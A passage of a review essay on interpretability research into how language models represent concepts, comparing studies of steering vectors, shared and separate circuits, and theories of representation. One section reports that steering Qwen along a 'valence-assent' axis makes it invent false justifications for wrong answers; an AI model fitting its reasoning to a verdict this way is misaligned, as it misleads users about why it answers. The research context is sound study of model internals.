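However, the J-lens vector for "big" might overlap with the one for 大, in which case the swap could have acted directly on the output word. They might overlap because the two words share a representation, but the overlap would still make the experiment weaker evidence that the model goes through an English-aligned concept before producing the Chinese answer. It would help to compare the depths at which swaps of "big" and 大 take effect, as the researchers did for the two-step questions, preferably for more than one antonym.

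In another example, one planned word served two operations in a line of verse. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" produced "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned word therefore influenced an earlier word as well as the rhyme.

### One axis for "good" and "true"

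The France swap tests whether a model uses the same concept to answer several questions. A model might also use one representation for several kinds of judgment. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that a single direction, which they call the valence-assent axis, represents both whether something is good and whether the model agrees that a claim is true.

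The researchers found the axis in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model had to choose A for support or B for opposition, or give a rating from 0 to 9. The researchers recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. They computed the axis from 134 statements with a rough balance of support and opposition.

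The analysis used layer 28 of 48 because the directions from the two answer formats were most similar there, with a correlation of 0.76. At this layer, the main direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choices. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. The 26.3% covers only activations at the last token of these prompts, so judgment may account for a different share of the model's activity elsewhere.

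The researchers then steered the model along this axis in other tasks. Pushing towards "support" made it rate the sentiment of news headlines as more positive, both on a 0–9 scale and when it answered M or N, so the axis doesn't just promote the letter A. When the model chose between two words with no other context, steering shifted its choice for pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The effects on value judgments and sentiment appeared in all eight models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

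These tests are good evidence that one direction can influence several kinds of judgment, but weaker evidence that the judgments share the same axis. Lu and colleagues computed a separate axis for simple facts, using statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'", and projected the activations from that task onto both this axis and the original one. The two sets of projections correlated at 0.995. For an axis based on whether words are positive or negative, the figure was 0.964. But the axes themselves correlated with the original at only 0.64 and 0.56. Across all eight models, these correlations between axes ranged from 0.33 to 0.80.

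Projections onto two different directions can be strongly correlated. Suppose the activations for false statements cluster around (−5, −5) and those for true statements around (5, 5), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Each coordinate has a variance of 25 + 1 = 26, and their covariance is 25, so their correlation is 25/26, or about 0.96, even though the two axes are at right angles. Any two directions that separate the same groups well will give similar projections.

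The lower correlations suggest a partly shared representation. If one treats 0.64 as a cosine, about 41% of the fact axis's squared length lies along the value axis, and the other 59% is orthogonal to it. A researcher could split the fact axis into these two parts and steer with each. If the orthogonal part changed factual judgments but not value judgments, the model would have a separable component for facts as well as the shared one.

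The axis also seems to represent agreement rather than truth. In the letter-order task, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 69% of the time. A classifier based on the main axis for that task scored 0.999 at predicting the model's own answers, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.72 at predicting the correct ones. Separate mechanisms might therefore evaluate facts and values and then write their results along a common direction, so sharing at layer 28 doesn't rule out modularity in earlier layers.

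Even the two ends of a valence axis may depend on different mechanisms. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) used patching and steering on open models and found that they process negative outcomes in early layers and positive ones mostly in middle to late layers. Reversing the valence while keeping the topic the same produced effects of opposite sign, so topic alone doesn't explain the result. The two ends could still share an axis in later layers, but the finding shows why identifying a single direction in one layer may explain little about how the model arrived at its position along it.

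### Steering the verdict and the reasoning

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis affects reasoning by having the model write out its reasoning before answering questions about alphabetical order or general facts. Steering against the truth made wrong answers more likely, and the model often invented reasons for them. For example, it justified placing "ice" before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when steered towards "No" and their shared classification when steered towards "Yes".

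In a more open-ended task, the model evaluated 30 debatable claims, including conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Another language model, whose ratings had agreed well with those of human experts, graded the arguments. When the model was pushed most strongly towards opposing the claims, 66.7% of its arguments were factually correct and consistent with their conclusions, compared with 36.7% when it was pushed most strongly towards supporting them. This difference is unsurprising for claims such as "Aliens have visited Earth", which have more good arguments against them than for them.

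The researchers conclude that the axis makes the model fit its reasoning to a verdict. But their intervention adds the vector at every token position, so it affects each step of the reasoning as well as the answer. The statement that "i" comes before "h" is itself a factual claim, and steering might have made the model accept it directly, without first settling on a verdict about "ice" and "house". Steering only during the reasoning, or only during the answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

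Stronger steering against the truth made the model more likely to reason correctly and then contradict that reasoning in its answer. Steering also changed answers about alphabetical order when the model had to answer before explaining. The axis can therefore influence an answer without first changing the written reasoning.

Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence when the model only has to compute something, such as 3 + 8, because the model doesn't have to agree or disagree. They don't test this prediction. If they are right, the axis would affect checking a sum but have little effect on producing one, which would be consistent with the separate arithmetic circuits that Bertolazzi and colleagues found.

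### Reading and writing as one code

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) makes a much broader claim of sharing. It argues that language models use a single entangled code for both reading and writing, whereas in humans brain damage can impair either ability without the other.

Its main evidence comes from comparing the unembedding with the input embedding, the matrix that turns each token into the vector that enters the first layer. GPT-2 and OPT models use the same matrix for both, so the comparison is informative only for the six Pythia models, which have 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and learn the two matrices separately.

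The paper combines several measures of how similarly the matrices arrange tokens, including whether each token has the same nearest neighbours in both. On the resulting index, 0 means the matrices are as different as two random ones and 1 means they are identical. The Pythia models scored 0.23–0.35, so their matrices are clearly related but closer to the random end of the scale.

In the 160-million-parameter model, one of these measures rose from 0.015 at the start of training to 0.494 after 4,000 steps, then fell to 0.210 by the end. Most of the later change came from the unembedding, which moved about three times as far from its starting values as the input embedding. This looks more like partial differentiation than the merging of two codes.

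Even a score of 1 wouldn't show that reading and writing share a representation. The measures ignore rotation, so two matrices could arrange the tokens identically in separate parts of the activation space and still score 1. A researcher could then change one without affecting the other. A common arrangement may also just reflect the vocabulary, since "cat" and "dog" occur in similar contexts whether the model is reading or predicting them.

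Saldaña Ulloa also tried to test whether comprehension and production fail together, but withdrew the results after finding problems with the method. In the first version, a model passed the comprehension test if it gave the correct form a higher probability than a particular wrong one, and passed the production test if the correct form was its most likely output. When both forms are single tokens, the most likely token is always more probable than the wrong form, so a model could never pass the production test while failing the comprehension test.

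A later version removed parts of the model and compared the damage to two scores:

comprehension = a − b

production = a − c

where a, b and c are the log-probabilities of the correct form, the wrong form and the model's most likely output. If an ablation lowers a by 2 and leaves b and c unchanged, both scores fall by 2, although the model has only become less likely to say one word. The two kinds of damage had correlations of 0.22–0.48 across three models, after controlling for the severity of each ablation. Removing the shared term algebraically reduced the correlation to 0.13, only marginally distinguishable from chance.

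The paper concludes that no pair of scores based on a model's output can isolate reading from writing. This is too general, because the argument applies only to scores taken from the same next-token prediction. Researchers can ask a comprehension question in one prompt and give a writing task in another, as in the experiments on naming and continuing Spanish. The scores then come from different predictions, so an intervention that changes one need not change the other. Repeating the ablations with separate prompts would test the claim about reading and writing more directly than comparing the two matrices.

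## Separate circuits for whole kinds of task

Researchers have also looked for separate parts in language models behind whole abilities other than reading and writing, such as grammar, arithmetic and reasoning about people, often using the human brain as a comparison. The brain's language network responds to both grammar and word meaning, but not to arithmetic or computer code. Maths, logic and code activate the multiple demand network instead. A third network supports reasoning about other minds, and a fourth supports reasoning about physical objects.

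Two studies looked for similar divisions in language models and seem to disagree. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found that tasks that share a brain network in people use overlapping neurons in models. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) found that circuits for grammar and word meaning overlap with each other barely more than they do with circuits for reasoning and factual recall.

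### The top 0.1% of neurons for 46 tasks

Han and colleagues used 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 physical reasoning tasks and 9 social ones. Each item is a pair of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". In another pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept only pairs on which a model got both answers right.

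They scored every neuron in the feed-forward blocks by attribution patching, the approximation that Bertolazzi and colleagues applied to connections. A neuron scores highly if its activation at the last token differs between the two prompts and the answer also depends on it. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons and compared tasks by

overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

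The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, or about 229 and 58 shared neurons for sets of 1,000. So even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Tasks in different domains still share far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 1,000 from a million neurons would share about one. Clustering the tasks by overlap alone recovered the four domains fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

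To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers changed the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did a second task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of the second task, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell.

| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
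|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The paper's main figures are average drops of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. Formal reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, and many of its tasks are variations on addition or multiplication. Weighting the four domains equally reduces the within-domain average to 19.1 points. The difference for social reasoning isn't statistically significant, but language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation.

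The size of these drops depends on using misleading replacement values. In Qwen2.5-32B, giving formal reasoning neurons misleading values lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, but setting them to their average activation lowered scores by only 8.0. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 1.8 points. The neurons can therefore change an answer, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

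### Topics, answers and brains

Tasks in the same domain also have similar topics and wording, which might explain the overlap. Han and colleagues clustered the tasks again by how similar their prompts were in meaning. The best similarity measure scored 0.39 at recovering the four domains, half the score of neuron overlap. When they controlled for similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains. But the estimated effect of domain was much smaller with the best measure (0.14) than with three cruder ones (0.38–0.47), so similar meaning probably accounts for some of the overlap.

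They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and found little separation among the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs but only 3–9% of the reasoning pairs, so they conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to do the tasks. This control is weaker than it seems, because GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, and the method can't find the neurons behind a change of answer if the answer doesn't change.

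Neither control accounts for the kind of answer each task requires. The scores come from the token just before the answer, where some neurons may simply promote a certain kind of output. All nine arithmetic tasks have a number as the answer, so a neuron that promotes numbers would look like a formal reasoning neuron. Feldhus and colleagues found components specific to an answer format in models judging text. A researcher could test for this by having the model answer sums with "yes" or "no" and express social judgments as numbers.

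The comparison with the brain is also indirect. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to brain networks based on earlier research, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner. They seem right to argue that saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation, because a model's training doesn't penalise active neurons. They also suggest that any intelligent system may need modules to prevent different computations from interfering with one another. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they aren't independent evidence for this, and the experiments don't vary the amount of interference.

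### Circuits that are enough for a task

Hanna and colleagues tested Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which is using language to do things such as reasoning or recalling facts. They studied five base models (not instruction-tuned) with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks included making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The five functional tasks included naming a country's capital, completing a date with a later year and remembering which box contains an apple.

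For each task, the researchers ranked the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks by their estimated effect. They then looked for the smallest set of top connections that was enough to do the task while every other connection carried values from a prompt with a different answer. They measured this by

faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the full model's preference for the right answer, m_C is its preference when only the circuit has the right values, and m_0 is its preference when nothing does. In the paper's illustration, a model reads "First, there was one trult. Now, there are two" and prefers "trults" to "trult" by 3.51. The preference is −2.41 on the altered prompt and 3.29 with the circuit, so the faithfulness is 5.70 / 5.92, or 0.96. The researchers required at least 0.85. The average circuit for each task contained between 0.4% and 4.75% of the connections.

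They compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the same ratio that Han and colleagues used, but applied to connections. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplied the circuit |

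Measured by overlap, formal tasks don't share a single circuit that would correspond to the brain's language network. Clustering the tasks by overlap grouped choosing a later year with three grammar tasks, and naming categories ("Roses are a type of flower") with three tasks about keeping track of a situation. Clustering by cross-task faithfulness separated all the formal tasks from the functional ones, but the typical formal circuit preserved only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. Hanna and colleagues conclude that models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms, and that different combinations of these can sometimes do the same task.

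Every circuit included every feed-forward block, and 69% of the connections common to all the circuits ran from one such block to another. But these common connections explain little of the overlap. Removing them reduced the median overlap across all pairs only from 0.11 to 0.10. The researchers also rewrote the functional tasks without ordinary language, such as "1842 < 18", to check whether the overlap came from reading sentences. In Llama 3 8B, overlap with the formal tasks was still low but not zero.

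### How much two circuits should overlap

An overlap of 0.11 is small but not negligible. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for three nearly identical versions of the later-year task in Llama 3 8B, which used dates, prices and a plain sequence of numbers. These circuits overlapped by only 0.25–0.31, although earlier research had found that circuits for such versions could perform one another's tasks well. Simulated random circuits mostly overlapped with real ones by less than 0.02.

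Overlap counts every connection equally, so it can be a poor measure of whether two circuits share a mechanism. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20. Their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. If those 20 account for nearly all of the performance on both tasks, either circuit could perform both. If the circuits instead share 80 connections, but one lacks a connection that the other's task requires, the overlap is 0.67 and the cross-task faithfulness may be close to zero. Cross-task faithfulness is better evidence of a shared mechanism, but it can also be high because a circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely.

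The search also adds uncertainty. Raising the required faithfulness from 85% to 90% didn't change the paper's conclusions, but the average circuit for the invented plurals shrank from 2.08% of the connections to 1.11%. If the search always found the smallest circuit, the average couldn't have shrunk, because any circuit that meets the 90% requirement also meets the 85% one. The search or the estimated effects must therefore vary between runs, and some of the overlaps probably do too.

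Methods borrowed from neuroscience can misidentify what neurons do. Hanna and colleagues discuss a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who looked for language neurons by comparing activations on sentences with activations on lists of nonwords. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so this comparison may select them regardless of their function. Setting them to zero can then damage the model in general, which would look like a loss of language ability.

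### Why the two studies disagree

Han and colleagues found 9.9% overlap within language, fairly close to the 15% that Hanna and colleagues found among their formal tasks. The studies differ mainly in the overlap between language and everything else, which was 1.0% in the first and 11% in the second.

The cutoff explains much of this. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with more and fewer neurons per task.

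| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

With 5% of neurons, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them, about the same as the ratio of 15% to 11%. The match is partly a coincidence, since one study counts neurons and the other counts connections. But it suggests that the few most influential neurons are specialised, while different tasks share more of the larger set of neurons that also contribute. A circuit that must be able to perform the task by itself includes more of that larger set.

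Counting connections can also hide specialisation, because two tasks can share a feed-forward block's connections while using different neurons within it. Each block in the larger models has about 30,000 neurons. The study of the larger models is instead biased towards finding specialisation, because it scores neurons only at the last token. This leaves out most of the processing of the prompt, which tasks are more likely to share.

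The two studies also use different tasks. Three of the eight language tasks in the larger study test the same rule, that "this" goes with a singular noun and "these" with a plural one. The formal tasks in the smaller study have less in common. Its functional group includes recalling facts, comparing numbers and following a situation. The three situation tasks had an average overlap of 0.27, so dividing the functional tasks into narrower groups would make the smaller study's results look more like those of Han and colleagues.

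Differences between the models may also contribute to the disagreement, but the evidence is weak. Among the six larger models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 3.5 at both 24 and 70 billion parameters. The highest ratio, 5.9, was in a model with 32 billion. None of the six was as small as the models Hanna and colleagues used. Running both methods on one model with the same tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

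The studies' cross-task results are consistent. Disturbing a task's neurons mainly harms performance on similar tasks, and keeping only a task's circuit mainly preserves performance on similar tasks.

### Recall and reasoning

The functional tasks included recalling facts and reasoning, which may also use separate circuits. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) looked for parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were more active during one than the other. Disabling the recall parts reduced accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning parts reduced it by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning, and disabling random parts reduced both by 2%.

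This has the form of a double dissociation, but the test had only 30 questions of each kind, so each of the larger effects amounts to four or five questions. The two sets of prompts also looked very different. A recall question might ask for the capital of France, whereas some reasoning questions asked the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from example sentences. Given this contrast, it isn't surprising that 74% of the attention heads showed a significant preference for one kind of prompt.

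Fartale and colleagues also claim that recall takes place in early and middle layers and reasoning in later ones. But their list of layers that consistently specialise in reasoning contains only layers 1, 2 and 18 of 28, and their list for recall extends to layer 25. In the abstract, they claim the same pattern for the Llama and Mistral families, but the paper describes experiments only on the Qwen model and leaves the other families to future research.

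### Modules without labels

All these studies chose the kinds of task in advance, so they couldn't discover a division that nobody had thought of. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, developed a method that needs no labels. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to each of a large set of texts. An algorithm then divided both the neurons and the texts into groups, pairing each group of neurons with a group of texts, and moved them one at a time to increase

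score = average activation of neurons on their own group's texts × balance

The balance term prevents one group from containing almost all the neuron–text pairs. The balance is 50 if two groups contain 50 pairs each, but only about 2 if they contain 99 and 1.

The algorithm scored higher than several standard clustering methods, but this doesn't show that the models are modular. It assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap, and it would also divide random activations into groups. A more informative test would be to shuffle each neuron's activations across the texts and measure how far the score falls. The groups might also reflect topics, such as medicine or cooking, rather than operations. To find out whether a group has a function, researchers would have to disable it and test the model on new tasks.

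Any method that sorts whole neurons can also miss modules. As described earlier, Saha and colleagues found separable directions in small tanh networks where deleting neurons gave no double dissociation. They also trained otherwise similar networks with softplus neurons, which use a different activation function. In those networks, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks, and deleting neurons produced a double dissociation with a score of 0.59. Whether neurons look modular can therefore depend on the type of neuron as well as on the tasks.

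Saha and colleagues point out that brain scans haven't reliably separated grammar from meaning within the language network, but suggest that the two might still separate at another level of description. So the contrast that Hanna and colleagues draw between a model's varied formal circuits and the brain's uniform language network may partly reflect what each method can detect.

### From separate circuits to separate concepts

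Even if two tasks have completely separate circuits, a model may represent the concepts they share only once. One set of neurons could read "cold" from a direction in the residual stream to predict whether water will freeze, while a separate set reads the same direction to predict whether someone wants a coat. Conversely, the same neurons could carry two representations of "cold" along different directions. Finding separate circuits for computing and checking a sum therefore doesn't establish whether those circuits share representations.

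Attribution with paired prompts depends on the difference between a neuron's activations on the two prompts, so it can't show whether two tasks share a concept that stays the same within each pair. In the pair "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", a neuron that represents only the 86 has the same activation both times and scores zero, even though the model needs that number to compute the sum.

An experiment on "cold" could connect the two levels. The prompts would describe frost on the windows and people's breath showing in the air, without stating the temperature. One question would ask whether a puddle outside will freeze or stay liquid, and the other whether Ali, who is standing outside, wants a coat or a fan. These questions resemble Han and colleagues' tasks for physical and social reasoning, respectively. The researcher would first find a circuit for each question and confirm that disabling either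 circuit leaves the model able to answer the other question.

The researcher would then estimate directions for "cold" and "hot" separately from each kind of prompt and swap them throughout the middle layers. The results would differ depending on which of the two possibilities is true.

| Prompts that supplied the directions | One shared representation | Separate representations |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle questions | Both answers change | Only the puddle answer changes |
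| Clothing questions | Both answers change | Only the clothing answer changes |

Each pair of directions would also have to track temperature in new descriptions rather than just promote the word "freeze" or "coat". If both answers changed, the researcher could repeat the swap while holding the puddle circuit at its original values. The model should then answer that the puddle will freeze but Ali wants a fan, which would show that two separate circuits read the same representation.

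## What a general theory would have to explain

Researchers studied the eight cases with different methods, and the strength of the evidence varies. In the table, "geometric" means that they compared directions but didn't show that changing one direction leaves the other operation intact.

| Operations | Where they separate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a language or character count, and using it to continue a text | J-lens directions | Single dissociation |
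| Copying nonsense tokens, and translating words | Attention heads | Double dissociation in Llama-2-7b, weaker in some other models |
| Applying a relation in open-ended and in multiple-choice questions | Directions of attention-head outputs | Mostly geometric |
| Computing a sum, and checking one | Circuits in different layers and at different token positions | Separate circuits, but no test for a dissociation |
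| Judging a request harmful, and refusing it | Directions, estimated at different token positions | Single dissociation |
| Detecting a concept, and steering towards it | Directions | Mostly geometric |
| Answering several questions about a country | No separation where the swap works | One swap changes several answers |
| Language tasks, and formal reasoning | Feed-forward neurons | Double dissociation |

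The middle column partly reflects where researchers looked, since functions that share neurons can still occupy separate subspaces, as Saha and colleagues found.

Neither double dissociation shows that a model represents one concept twice. The heads that copy nonsense tokens work regardless of meaning, and the neurons for language and for formal reasoning may read the same concepts. The experiments on languages and character counts provide stronger evidence, because the model seems to carry the same information in two forms, but nobody has yet changed the second form, so they don't establish a double dissociation.

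A theory that covered all eight cases would have to:

- say what makes two states instantiations of one concept, so that "harmful" followed by "refuse" doesn't count as "harmful" twice
- predict which operations share an instantiation, such as naming Spanish and recalling a Spanish author
- explain what keeps separate instantiations consistent, and why a model can compute 13 but accept 16
- explain how training produces instantiations
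- say when a finding holds for another operation or model, since the two copying routes are clear in Llama-2-7b but not in Pythia-6.9b

### When two states carry the same concept

The similarity between two vectors doesn't establish whether they represent the same concept. A large format component can hide a shared relation, as in the antonym example, and similarity can also be misleadingly high. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) used nine mathematical procedures to sort words into categories and compared the results with human judgments. The procedures disagreed most about "crowbar". Four grouped it with birds because they used a vector averaged over pieces of the word, one of which was "crow". That vector's cosine similarity was 0.735 with "crow" and at most 0.32 with other tools. Because all four procedures used the same vectors, their agreement was not independent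 evidence. Two probes trained on the same activations can agree for the same reason.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the state that carries its content, from its format, the way that state is structured. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a language model can have several of each, and that a representation's format depends partly on the operations that use it. Suppose the vectors for "cold", "mild" and "hot" lie in that order along a line. On Mallory's view, the model uses this order to represent temperature only if some operation depends on that order, for example by comparing distances between the vectors. Attention heads can do this because they compute dot products between vectors. If every component only checked which of the three vectors was present, the order would still exist but the model would not be using it.

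One vector can play different roles in different operations. A circuit that predicts whether a puddle will freeze may depend only on whether the temperature is below zero, while a circuit that chooses between a jumper and a thick coat depends on how cold it is. Swapping "cold" for "hot" would change both outputs, but swapping "cold" for "very cold" might change only the choice of clothing. That result would look like a single dissociation even though both circuits read the same vector. An experimenter has to try several values of a concept before concluding that two operations use different states.

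Some definitions rule out multiple instantiations. Mallory originally defined the match between vehicles and the things they represent as a partial isomorphism, which pairs each vehicle with a different content. After criticism from Corey Maley, Mallory now prefers a homomorphism, which preserves structure but lets two vehicles have the same content. A theory of functional modularity needs the second definition, because two states that carry "Spanish" are two vehicles with the same content.

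Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence alone can't establish what a state represents. Belief is one of their examples. A person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept during a trial that a client is innocent. Both states affect what the person says and does, so a probe that predicts which statements a model treats as true can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Philosophers distinguish them by how they vary across contexts. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and is otherwise stable.

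Concepts that usually occur together are also hard to separate with probes. A direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones may instead track what is reasonable, or what experts widely believe. In Friedman and Duede's example, results for models trained on the board game Othello differ greatly depending on whether researchers describe the game in terms of black and white or "my turn" and "your turn".

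Their argument is strongest against probes used alone. A swap is partly a behavioural test, because researchers judge it by the model's answers to different questions. Behaviour alone can't always show how many representations a model has, since a model with one representation of Spanish and a model with two could give identical answers to every prompt. Researchers need to observe behaviour in many contexts to find out what a state represents, and they need interventions to count the states.

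A reasonable criterion would combine the two. Two states would represent the same concept if both track it in new contexts, each drives at least one operation, and their values correspond. For "Spanish" and "French", the values correspond if setting both states to "French" makes every operation behave as it would on a French passage. The refusal direction fails this criterion because it doesn't track harmfulness.

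Friedman and Duede also mention fragmentation, the view that what someone believes can depend on the context. A fragmented model might treat a claim as true when it answers a question and ignore it when it writes a story. There may be no single answer to what such a model believes unless we specify the operation.

### Thirteen operations and which ones might share

A theory also needs a list of operations to make predictions about. Shani identifies thirteen that recur in research on animal and human cognition and on AI: abstraction, analogy, categorisation, communication, composition, contextualisation, discrimination, generalisation, grounding, inference, learning, similarity and revision. Shani doesn't claim the list is complete, but illustrates each with "zebra" and writes it as a function with inputs and an output. The table shows six of the thirteen.

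| Operation | Example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | Recognising a new animal at the zoo as a zebra | An instance | A concept |
| Discrimination | Telling a zebra from a horse | An instance and two concepts | Yes or no |
| Inference | Concluding that a zebra is a herbivore | Existing knowledge | New knowledge |
| Similarity | Judging a zebra closer to a horse than to a giraffe | Two concepts | A degree |
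| Composition | Combining "horse" and "stripes" | Concepts and a relation | A concept |
| Revision | Learning that an okapi is not a kind of zebra | A concept and evidence | A concept |

The inputs and outputs give some idea of which operations should share a representation. Suppose a model is given a description of a striped, horse-like animal and has to say what it eats. If it first categorises the animal as a zebra and then infers that it eats plants, inference has to use the result of categorisation. The question about the animal that spins webs has the same structure. Discrimination doesn't have to produce a concept for another operation to use, since stripes alone may be enough to tell a zebra from a horse. This may be why a model can detect a French sentence in a Spanish passage after the swap, or compare two written numbers without having the correct sum.

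However, the list is too coarse to predict the results in detail. Giving a country's capital, language or continent all count as inference, so the France swap shows sharing within one of the thirteen operations rather than across several. Completing a pair of antonyms is arguably a single operation, analogy, yet its Function Vectors differ greatly between question formats. The list also has no entry for refusing a request.

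The distinction between automatic and flexible tasks makes a more specific prediction, but it risks being circular. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that a task's independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automaticity. Under that definition, the distinction can't predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space, because researchers would have to test this before they could classify the task. A useful theory would base its predictions on something researchers can measure beforehand, such as how often the training text requires an operation or how many circuits read the concept.

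### How separate instantiations could stay consistent

If a model has two instantiations of a concept, something has to make them agree most of the time. In the character-count experiment, the state that controls the line break and the one that produces the stated count could be related in three ways. Each possibility predicts a different result when researchers change one of the states before the other has used it.

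| Relation between the states | Changing the stated-count state affects | Changing the line-break state affects |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes both from the text | The stated count | The line break |
| The stated-count state comes from the line-break state | The stated count | Both |
| The line-break state comes from the stated-count state | Both | The line break |

The swap changed only the stated count, and number words were nearly absent when the model only had to continue the text. Both results are evidence against the third possibility. The other two remain open until someone tests them by changing the line-break state.

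The model's ordinary mistakes might also help show whether its stated character count comes from the line-break state or from a separate computation. If the count comes from the line-break state, the model should often miscount the characters in lines that it breaks too late. If the computations are separate, the errors should be less closely related, though they could still be related because unusual characters might confuse both computations.

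Training might keep separate states consistent because the text is mostly consistent. A model that learns to continue Spanish passages also learns from passages that describe a text as Spanish. Training probably does less to keep states about character counts consistent, because writers rarely say how long their lines are.

Two reliable states can still conflict if one appears too late, as the correct sum does in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. A theory therefore has to account for both what each state represents and when an operation reads it. Otherwise it would predict that any model that can compute a sum can also check it.

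### How training produces instantiations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found a J-space in a base model, so learning to predict text is enough to produce one. The researchers don't know when in training it appears, whether it appears gradually or suddenly, or how it depends on model size.

They do report a case in which training one operation affected another. They trained a model to state ethical principles when somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but did not train it directly on ethical behaviour. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space in those situations, and ablating the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

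If a model used unconnected states to state a principle and to act on it, training it to state the principle should have had little effect on how it acts. Transfer alone doesn't prove that the two operations share a state, because the same training could change two separate states, so the ablation is the more important result. But transfer is a useful first test because researchers can look for it before they know where a model represents a concept.

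Research suggests that training can produce simpler mechanisms in a fairly regular way. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* describes a study of previous-token heads, which supply information to induction heads. Trott measured attention to the preceding token throughout training in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each size. Models of the same size developed these heads at very similar times. Larger models developed them earlier and faster, and their best heads attended more strongly to the preceding token.

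Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what happened when they were removed, so the study doesn't establish their function. The same approach could still show whether two instantiations of a concept appear together or one after the other. If the state that controls line breaks always appeared first, it would be more plausible that the stated count develops from it.

### When circuits in two models do the same thing

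Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond. The most important is function, meaning that disabling each circuit has a similar effect on behaviour. Circuits can also emerge at similar points in training, occupy similar layers, have similar internal structure and connections, or resemble each other in more basic properties, such as their position in the space of possible weights. Induction heads correspond in the first four ways, and Trott doesn't know of any research on the fifth. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the second head in layer 4 to do the same job after a model is retrained.

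Two models can agree in some of these ways and differ in others. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared how Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B process 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For a loop, some prompts contained an actual loop, while others contained the word "for" in a comment, a string or a variable name. If A is the set of neurons active on all the loop prompts and B is the corresponding set for the bare word, then

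concept fraction = neurons in A but not in B / neurons in A

If 200 neurons respond to loops and 150 of them also respond to the bare word, the fraction is 50/200, or 0.25.

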